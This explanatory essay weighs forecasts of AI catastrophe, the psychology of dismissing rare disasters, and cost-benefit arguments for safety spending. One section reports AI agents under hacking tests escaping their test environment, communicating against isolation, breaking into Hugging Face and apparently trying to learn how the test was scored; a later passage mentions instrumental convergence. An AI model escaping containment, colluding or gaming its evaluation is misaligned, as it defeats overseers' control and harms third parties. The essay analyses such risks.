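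In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, found the same pattern when he scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which was higher than most people's forecast. AI systems reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, a successor to the one by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems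 in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Forecasters haven't always done so badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in one survey the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's worst miss is more worrying, because forecasters underestimated the result of a test of hacking skill by 20 percentage points. An older analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus, hosted by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, found that people had underestimated test scores but overestimated other signs of progress, such as growth in computing power. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far. High test scores do not directly lead to changes in the world, harmful or otherwise.

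What does this imply for the superforecasters' low estimates of risk? It helps to split the estimate in two:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(very advanced AI) × P(catastrophe given very advanced AI)

The poor record is mainly evidence about the first factor. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. If superforecasters were wrong only about the speed of progress, correcting the mistake would multiply their estimate by four or five. Their estimate would still be well below the experts', because the two groups also disagree about what very advanced AI would do.

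LEAP's two scenarios allow a similar calculation. Suppose a skeptic gives rapid progress a 10% chance and slow progress 90%, ignoring the possibilities in between. The panel's figures then imply a 2.8% risk by 2100 (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%). If recent events raise the skeptic's estimate of rapid progress to 50%, the risk rises to 6%. The same change would roughly triple the risk by 2030, from 0.17% to 0.54%. These increases are substantial, but the skeptic would still think disaster unlikely.

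Superforecasters may habitually bet on the status quo, which would explain why they expected less change than experts did in both AI and green technology. They were wrong about AI, but closer to the truth than experts about green technology. By 2024, machines were removing 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. Betting on the status quo is sensible for most questions, but it will produce a low estimate of any catastrophe, whether or not the danger is real.

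Across all the tournament questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Most individuals did worse than a simple rule that projected the current trend forward. The most accurate individuals had no distinctive view of long-term risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far been little help in deciding whose estimates of catastrophe to believe.

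The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters have raised their estimate of AI's overall impact since 2025 by about twice as much as experts have. They now expect some milestones earlier than experts do, such as AI systems succeeding 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters expect this by 2028, while the experts' median is 2030.

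### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published a report in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but many of them found a way to communicate and worked together on the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

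This event was minor in severity. It harmed far fewer people than an ordinary power cut, and it doesn't meet the definition of loss of control, because people regained control without extreme cost. It deserves more weight as evidence about likelihood. Loss of control requires capability, harmful propensity and an environment that allows it, and all three were present in a mild form and observed directly rather than inferred from a multiple-choice test.

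How far should it move an estimate? Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies' safeguards are either leaky or sound, and that someone thinks each equally probable. They would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if safeguards are leaky and 0.1% if they are sound, which averages to 0.55%. They also think that a break-in like this one had a 60% chance of happening with leaky safeguards and a 10% chance with sound ones. After the break-in, the probability that safeguards are leaky is

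0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

and the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 0.87%. The estimate has grown by more than half, but it hasn't grown tenfold. Someone who had already been sure that safeguards were leaky would have no reason to change it at all.

Two considerations support a smaller update. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so they may have been more likely to break into a real system than agents doing office work. Companies can also learn from the incident, which would lower the risk from later systems. On the other hand, the agents escaped from an environment that specialists had designed to hold them, and most businesses that use AI agents have nothing comparable.

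The break-in also makes some well-known assessments outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. That conclusion covered systems only up to early 2026. METR measures the longest software tasks, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest such time for any model was 1.5 hours on April 20 and just over three hours by May 8, after METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. On June 12, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's newest models. The break-in followed in July, and in September OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

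None of this shows that an AI system could now defeat a determined effort to stop it. Evading every government on Earth is very different from solving a mathematics problem. But the February conclusion can't be relied on to describe current systems, and the surveys are out of date too. The Delphi experts gave their last answers in November 2025, and the LEAP survey on catastrophe closed on June 10, 2026, so neither panel knew about the break-in.

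An incident like this would be easier to weigh if people had said beforehand what would change their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends naming concrete, observable triggers for revising a forecast, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. An escape from a test environment would fit well on that list. A forecaster who wrote in 2025 that such an escape would double their estimate would now have to double it or explain why not.

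## Why people dismiss unlikely disasters, and when they overreact

Bengio and colleagues suggest in passing, without offering evidence, that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic. Psychologists and economists have tested this idea since the 1970s, mostly with small gambles and insurance policies. They have found that some people ignore a small chance of a loss while others pay far more than the expected loss to eliminate it, and both groups often appear in the same experiment.

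### Odds that someone states

Prospect theory, the best-known theory of how people treat small probabilities, predicts that people give them too much weight rather than dismiss them. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and worked out which sure amount each student considered equivalent to each gamble. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 like a certain loss of $14, although the expected loss is $4.

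They summarized such choices with a curve that converts a stated probability *p* into a *decision weight* *w*, which measures how much the outcome seems to count when people choose. For losses, the curve is

*w* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)^1.45

where *a* is *p* raised to the power 0.69, and *b* is (1 − *p*) raised to the same power. If *p* is 1%, then *a* is 0.042, *b* is 0.993 and *w* is about 0.04. A stated 1% chance of a loss therefore counts about as much as 4% should.

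| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Decision weights can differ from beliefs. The students knew the chance was 1%, because the computer screen told them so, but they still chose as if it were larger. People also misjudge how often events happen. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimated that of common ones. Outside the laboratory, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2012), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied the deductibles people chose for their real insurance policies and found that customers gave small probabilities much more weight than they deserved.

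Taken literally, the theory implies that people worry too much about improbable disasters. Hazard A, a 50% chance of killing 20 people, and hazard B, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million, have equal expected losses. Tversky and Kahneman also found that large losses feel slightly smaller than they are, which they modeled by raising the loss to the power 0.88. If people responded to deaths as they do to monetary losses, the two formulas together would predict that B feels about 16 times as bad as A.

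But the theory shouldn't be taken literally for probabilities that small. Tversky and Kahneman claim a fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and they warn that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". Even the figure of 4% rests on little data, because the students faced only two simple gambles with a 1% chance of a loss. In the other, the median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 like a certain loss of $3, which is not far above the expected loss of $2.

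### Odds that people learn for themselves

Outside the laboratory, people are rarely told the odds. A person deciding whether to back up a hard drive relies mostly on how often a drive has failed before. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of options. Half read a description of the odds, and the other half learned about them by clicking two unlabeled buttons, one for each option. Each click drew one outcome from that option, and students could click as often as they liked before making a choice for real money.

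One problem resembles a decision about insurance. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who had read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who had clicked the buttons.

The main reason is that small samples usually misrepresent how often rare events happen. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each draw, someone who sees 20 draws has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of never seeing it. About 17% of people will see it once, which makes it look like a 5% risk, and the remaining 2% or so will see it more often. These impressions average out to the true 1%, but about four people in five have never seen the event, and the rest have seen it happen at least five times as often as its real rate.

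The students in the experiment drew a median of only 15 times across the two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied, which affected their choices. When the rare event was bad, students who had seen it too rarely chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the other students.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On its main measure, choices from description and choices from experience differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The difference was about 20 points when one option was certain, and it nearly vanished when both were risky. Paying for protection is closer to the first case, since the cost is certain and the disaster isn't. Small samples were the largest cause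 of the difference. In 36% of the choices from experience, people had not seen every possible outcome. But some of the difference remained even when the samples matched the true odds.

"Rare" in these experiments usually means a probability of up to 20%, which is not rare by the standards of disaster planning. The rarer an event is, the more draws it takes to see one. By the rule of three, someone needs about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% event at least once.

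Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this could explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination. The doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen. The doctor's experience happens to support the right decision here, so underweighting rare events is not always harmful.

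### Who buys insurance

Insurance gives a more direct test, because people have to put a price on a small risk. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) asked people to imagine drawing a ball from each of several urns. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 carried a loss of 1,000 points. In another, 250 balls in 1,000 each carried a loss of 4 points. The expected loss from every urn was 1 point, and so was the price of insurance. People bought more insurance against the small, likely losses, even though a cautious person should most want to insure against the rare, large one. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people might not protect themselves at all against a loss whose probability falls below some threshold.

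This experiment best supports Bengio's claim, but it has not replicated consistently. Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure* describes several attempts to repeat it, which produced every possible pattern of results. In 2000 he reported his own attempt, with 118 students in Vienna. He stated the risk as a number of losses per thousand instead of using urns, and used money instead of points. The price of insurance again equaled the expected loss.

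| Probability of the loss | Size of the loss | Students who would insure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil concluded that the unusual urns and points had produced the original preference. People who later risked money they had earned in a quiz behaved like his students. Even so, about 40% of the Vienna students declined to buy protection against the largest loss at a fair price.

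In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) let people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. When the loss was more likely, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At a 1% chance, people split into two camps, with some bidding nothing and others bidding much more than the insurance was worth. This split is probably the most important finding, and averages hide it. It also appeared with a 1% chance of losing $40, and 50 rounds of practice did not bring the camps together. The lack of change may not be surprising, since about 60% of people who face a 1% risk 50 times never see the loss.

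In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) used higher stakes and lower odds, and again found that many people would pay nothing for protection while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Some participants knew the exact probability of the loss, and others had only vague information. Those with vague information were less likely to pay nothing, and the ones who would pay offered more. But making a vague probability 1,000 times as high hardly changed the amounts. How worried people felt predicted what they would pay much better than how probable they thought the loss was.

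Going without insurance against a rare disaster can be sensible. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) point out in *Neglecting Disaster* that it takes time and effort to discover the true probability of a rare event. If a homeowner would need a weekend of reading to learn whether a flood policy is a good deal, and expects to gain $30 from knowing, they can reasonably skip the reading. This reasoning weakens as the possible loss grows, and it doesn't excuse an institution that can do the research once for millions of people.

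People may also dismiss a risk because they consider it over too short a period. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, argued that drivers left their seat belts off because they thought about one trip at a time. If a trip carries a 1 in 4 million chance of death, the risk is hard to care about, but it adds up to about 1% over 40,000 trips. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, examine whether it helps to state the risk over a longer period. For example, a 1% annual chance of a flood is a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage. They caution that people with their own experience of a risk may ignore the stated odds.

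### Near misses and the *Challenger* launch

A near miss can mislead people even though it contains a warning. In a 2008 experiment, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or survived a serious fault by luck. People rated the manager whose mission survived by luck much more like the one whose mission succeeded than the one whose mission failed.

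In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Residents feel safe after a hurricane misses their town if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen. If a tree has crushed the neighbor's car, they are more likely to see the hurricane as a disaster that *almost* happened, and to take more care.

NASA had made the same mistake before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. Several earlier flights had landed safely with damaged seals, and managers came to treat some damage as normal.

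The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes the managers' figure as the level of risk they aimed for. If so, that may partly explain the gap, because it is easy to slip from setting a target to believing that one has met it.

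The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss were very weak evidence either way, like the quiet years under hazard B. If the engineers were right, such a record had a 79% chance of occurring (0.99²⁴), and if the managers were right, it was almost certain. To observe a loss rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed to launch a shuttle every day for 274 years, with about one loss.

A single loss, however, was strong evidence for the engineers' figure, because a loss was 1,000 times as probable on that figure as on the managers'. Suppose someone had been 99% sure of the managers' figure and had given the engineers' figure the other 1%. After 24 successes and one loss, this person should have been about 89% sure that the engineers were right. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of 1 in 68.

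Freezing weather was forecast for the launch, and cold rubber seals badly, so neither average was the relevant number. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster supplier Thiokol, had warned six months earlier of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours against it. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but they overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected on a conference call. One official asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

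The managers had specific evidence that a disaster was not unlikely that morning, and their schedule gave them a reason to discount that evidence. So they were not simply dismissing an unlikely event. Boisjoly's case is also unusually clear, because he was an expert on the part that failed. Engineers raise many warnings that turn out to be wrong, and those launches are rarely written about.

### Numbers too large to feel

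Dismissing a disaster can also mean grasping its probability but not its size. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have pictured one oil-soaked bird and priced the picture. (They may also have been naming a reasonable donation to a good cause, which wouldn't depend much on the number of birds.)

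Prospect theory implies a milder drop in sensitivity than this. With its exponent of 0.88, a loss 1,000 times as large still feels about 440 times as bad. But if people respond to deaths more as they did to the birds, eight billion deaths will not seem much worse than eight million, and people will hardly notice the severity that is supposed to make up for a low probability.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener combined these ideas in a 2016 article on what he called the "tragedy of the uncommons". He accepts that the public often worries more than experts do about unusual dangers, but argues that the pattern reverses for the rarest and largest catastrophes. No one has lived through them, so no example comes to mind, and the death tolls numb people. The usual deterrents fail as well. A company can't expect a lawsuit if the disaster it causes would destroy the courts, so even a perfectly rational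 company could neglect such a risk.

### Frightening possibilities

Some small risks get far too much attention. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls one cause *probability neglect*: when an outcome is frightening enough, people react to it and ignore how likely it is. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1%, and $10 when it was 99%. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of it as to avoid a 1% chance.

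In a similar test, Harvard law students said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description, the average was $59 for a risk of 1 in a million and $241 for a risk ten times as high. When the description emphasized how gruesome and painful the cancer was, the averages were $211 and $250. Paying $211 to remove a risk of 1 in a million implies spending $211 million for each cancer prevented. But the groups were very small, one with only 13 students, and nobody had to pay. The shock in the earlier test was hypothetical too.

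Fear can also make one cause of a disaster seem like a bigger risk than all causes combined. People offered to pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause, including terrorism. Naming loss of control as the cause had a similar effect in the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite evidence that people grow more concerned about a tiny risk when they discuss it, even if they mostly hear that the danger is minute.

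Overreaction and dismissal can both come from the habit of sorting dangers into "could happen to me" and "won't happen." A person who does this will spend too much on the first group and nothing on the second, and won't notice a thousandfold change in probability within either. This habit would explain the two camps of bidders better than a general tendency to exaggerate small risks or to ignore them.

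### Which errors apply to loss of control

Nobody has run these experiments with loss of control over AI as the hazard, so applying them takes some guesswork.

| Condition | Usual error | Does it hold for loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone states a small probability | Giving it too much weight | Partly. Surveys state numbers, but the numbers conflict |
| People rely on what they have seen | Treating the risk as zero | Yes. No one has seen a permanent loss of control |
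| A dangerous incident ends harmlessly | Mistaking luck for safety | Yes, after each incident that people contain |
| The outcome is vivid and frightening | Ignoring how unlikely it is | For some people. Films supply images, but experts describe few details |
| Working out the odds takes effort | Not trying | Yes for individuals, much less for governments |

The second row probably matters most. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years has had about a thousand harmless days with it, and can easily forget that none of them involved the more capable systems still to come. People who build AI have even more of this experience, like the doctor with the vaccines, while people who only read about AI encounter the risk as a number or a story. This difference would lead the two groups to different conclusions even if they had read the same surveys. Experience can't be the only influence,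 since many AI researchers give substantial probabilities of catastrophe.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a near miss that people can describe as defenders regaining control or as the failure of a test environment built by specialists. Dillon and Tinsley's work suggests that the description people choose will affect how cautious they become, although the facts are the same.

Motives can also affect how people judge risk. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have financial reasons to think the risk is small, and that people like to believe they are doing good. They are right to raise this, but a researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous also has a reason to conclude that it is.

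There is less direct evidence on how the public sees AI catastrophe. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harms such as bias, or as beneficial. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. The lower concern about catastrophe could reflect dismissal, but it could equally reflect a sensible judgment that immediate harms are more certain.

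Another 2025 survey, by Severin Field, covered 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain power. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Some of them may be dismissing an argument they have never heard. Or people who find the whole subject implausible may see no reason to learn its vocabulary.

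### Dismissal and reasoned doubt

It's unfair to assume that anyone who gives a low probability is biased. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave reasons for their low estimates of extinction from AI. They may be wrong, but they weren't dismissing the risk, since they still ranked AI first for extra spending on prevention.

Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticizes two articles from 2023, a *Nature* editorial that referred to "fearmongering narratives" and a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Every disaster that hasn't happened yet is hypothetical, so calling this one hypothetical gives no information about how probable it is. Price also objects that *Nature* questioned the motives of worried scientists without assembling comparable expertise on the other side. That is a fair criticism of the argument, but it doesn't show that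 the editors were biased, since a person could think the risk is real and still want journalists to spend more time on present harms.

Asking what would change a person's mind can help show whether they have estimated a risk or merely dismissed it. Someone who has reasoned their way to 1 in 10,000 can name the step in the argument that they reject, and would be alarmed to learn that the true figure was 1 in 100, while someone who has just assumed the disaster won't happen will be equally unconcerned by either figure. The same question works for people who are very worried, who should worry much less if the risk fell from 10% to 0.01%.

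Even when people are clearly biased about a danger, their bias does not change its probability. A person who ignores a danger only because they have never seen it may still be right that it is negligible. The *Challenger* engineers were right about the cold seals regardless of why the managers disagreed with them.

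## The argument for attending to a small chance of a very large loss

The case for paying attention to loss of control has four premises:

1. Loss of control could be extremely severe.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability that warrants attention.
4. Some useful measures cost less than the loss they avert in expectation.

If all four are true, people should study loss of control and take at least the cheapest effective measures against it. Whether governments should restrict AI, and how much they should spend, also depends on what each measure costs and how much good it does.

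### Objections to the severity and the probability

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers signed it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues disagreed in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that AI does none of these. They also argue that because AI systems need people to supply electricity, build chips and repair machines, even a superintelligent system would have reason to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen.

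This dependence protects people only while it lasts, and it doesn't protect everyone, since people who need plants still clear forests. One of their own examples is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, which probably helped to cause a mass extinction that eliminated three-quarters of all species. They use it to show that superior intelligence isn't what causes extinctions, but it also shows that one form of life can wipe out many others without meaning to. They also accept that a flawed AI system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions of people. Eight million deaths would be a thousandth of the loss in human extinction, so the argument would justify roughly a thousandth of the spending.

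Richards and colleagues mainly dispute the probability. They think extinction from AI is possible but very unlikely, and that people would get plenty of warning. Before machines could do without humans, they would have to run mines, power plants and chip factories, and each step toward that would be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene.

Most estimates from forecasters and AI researchers are too high to call negligible, although skeptics can fairly doubt them. Checkpoints help only if people notice them and have a remedy ready. An AI system that hid its goals might pass several without causing alarm, and the safety research might take longer than the time left. It is sensible to use checkpoints for monitoring, but they are a poor reason to delay the research.

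*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the people who signed the statement believe that today's systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, companies should shut down their data centers. If they don't, the danger is less pressing than a war or a pandemic that is already happening. But this argument leaves out preparation time, because a danger ten years away is urgent now if the defense takes ten years to build.

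### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price defends the premise that the larger a possible loss, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. The title is his slogan for this premise, and he wanted it to be as familiar to scientists as "correlation is not causation".

The principle rests on the difference in harm between acting on a false alarm and ignoring a real danger. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

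The threshold is easy to work out. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed warning. If acting would prevent the harm, it is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which means that *p* must be greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). Suppose that a night of observation costs $2,000 and a missed heart attack is as bad as losing $1 million. The hospital should then keep anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of a heart attack. In the courtroom, suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The jury should then convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%.

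The slogan is right that the threshold falls if *M* grows and *F* stays the same, but it omits that the threshold also depends on *F*. A tiny probability of disaster is enough when a false alarm would waste a few research grants, but the probability has to be much higher when a false alarm would deprive the world of a useful technology for ten years. Price was mostly criticizing journal editors for dismissing a risk, and they would have lost almost nothing by taking it seriously.

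Price also concludes that people who want to set the risk aside bear the burden of proof and need to be extremely confident. Even experts, he argues, must allow for the chance that they are mistaken. He thinks anyone who calls this unfair has misunderstood risk management. His argument is convincing when the question is whether to investigate a risk. But his own courtroom example shows that the burden can fall on those who want to act against the risk when their response would harm people, as a ban on those people's work might.

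A related worry is that anyone could justify anything by claiming it might prevent a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

### The comparison with air travel

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. There are about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, which is roughly one in every 10 million flights.

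A rate of one in 10 million per flight is hard to apply to human extinction, which can happen only once. To apply it to AI, we have to decide what counts as a flight. If the entire development of advanced AI is one flight, the total risk must stay below one in 10 million. If each new model is a flight, 300 models could together carry a risk of about one in 33,000. At the same rate, someone who takes 500 flights in a lifetime accepts a risk of about one in 20,000.

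The comparison also leaves out severity. Suppose a serious accident kills 150 people. Each flight then has an expected toll of 0.000015 deaths, and an event that would kill eight billion people has the same expected toll only if its probability is about one in 500 trillion. Matching the 450 deaths in a whole year of flying instead gives a limit of about one in 18 million per year. The same comparison can therefore support limits that differ by a factor of about 30 million.

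Airlines can also measure their accident rate, because they fly tens of millions of times a year. By the rule of three, showing that a risk is below one in 10 million would take 30 million trials without a disaster. No AI company could run that many trials, so applying the limit strictly would amount to a ban. A ban might be justified, but that would need a separate argument.

Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. This supports the more modest conclusion that a person who gives AI a 1% chance of killing everyone can't reasonably dismiss the danger just because 1% is small.

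### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss *L* and has probability *p*. A safety measure costs *C* and lowers the probability by *d*. The expected loss without the measure is *pL*. With it, the total is (*p* − *d*)*L* + *C*, which is smaller than *pL* when

*d* × *L* > *C*

This is the *break-even rule*: a measure is worth taking if the reduction in probability, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost.

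For example, if eight billion lives are worth $1 million each, human extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. Lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, would be worth $800 billion.

A million dollars per life is low by American standards. US agencies use about $10 million, which they infer from how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, or what extra wages they will accept for a small increase. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. One estimate of the cost of extinction used only $50,000 per life, and at that value the same reduction in extinction risk is worth $40 billion.

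These prices apply only to small reductions in risk. The rule seems to imply that people should pay $800 trillion to lower the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, which is more than the world's total wealth. A measure can also pass the test without being the best use of money. A $10 billion program that averts $20 billion of expected losses should wait if another would avert $50 billion for the same price.

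The total probability *p* does not appear in the final rule, so people who disagree about the overall danger could still agree on a measure. But *d* usually depends on *p*. Suppose a measure would remove a fiftieth of the risk, whatever the risk is. Someone who starts from 5% gets a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, worth $8 trillion. Someone who starts from 0.01% gets a reduction worth $16 billion. Both could support a $10 billion research program, but only the first could support a restriction that costs $1 trillion.

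### Two estimates of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back on economic activity in response, giving up nearly 4% of GDP (the country's yearly output). If an AI catastrophe is at least as likely to kill a given person, a similar sacrifice might make sense, though Jones says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

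He then valued the risk directly. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, this single payment for one danger comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

Jones added that allowance with a model. Its main version assumes:

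- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- People care only about their own lives, and future generations count for nothing.

Under the model, Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

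The 15.8% figure fails the break-even rule. Eliminating the removable risk of half a percentage point would be worth $50,000 per person at $10 million a life, but spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years comes to $134,000. The March 2025 version of the model seems to use inconsistent units. It uses ten-year income to calculate how effective spending is but one-year income to value a life, which makes lives look ten times as valuable relative to income. With consistent units, the best amount to spend is zero under the main assumptions, which put the risk at 1%, and 15.8% if the risk is 10%. Most of the simulations would also give zero.

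This result depends heavily on how effective the spending is, so it doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste. In the main version of the model, spending an entire year of American output reduces the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. The first few billion dollars could easily be worth spending if they went to neglected research that worked much better than that.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a more optimistic assumption. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, at a cost to the United States of less than $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe, which they define as at least five billion deaths, by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

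1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit may not arrive for ten years. Discounting it by 7% a year, the highest rate US agencies use, leaves $646 billion.

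The package's benefits exceed its cost by $246 billion, even without counting benefits to anyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for lives and discounting, and they think the package would more realistically reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. The weak point is their assumption that it would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 points. They defend this by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit the available evidence, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This states the assumption clearly but gives no evidence for it. The package would not be worthwhile if the reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points.

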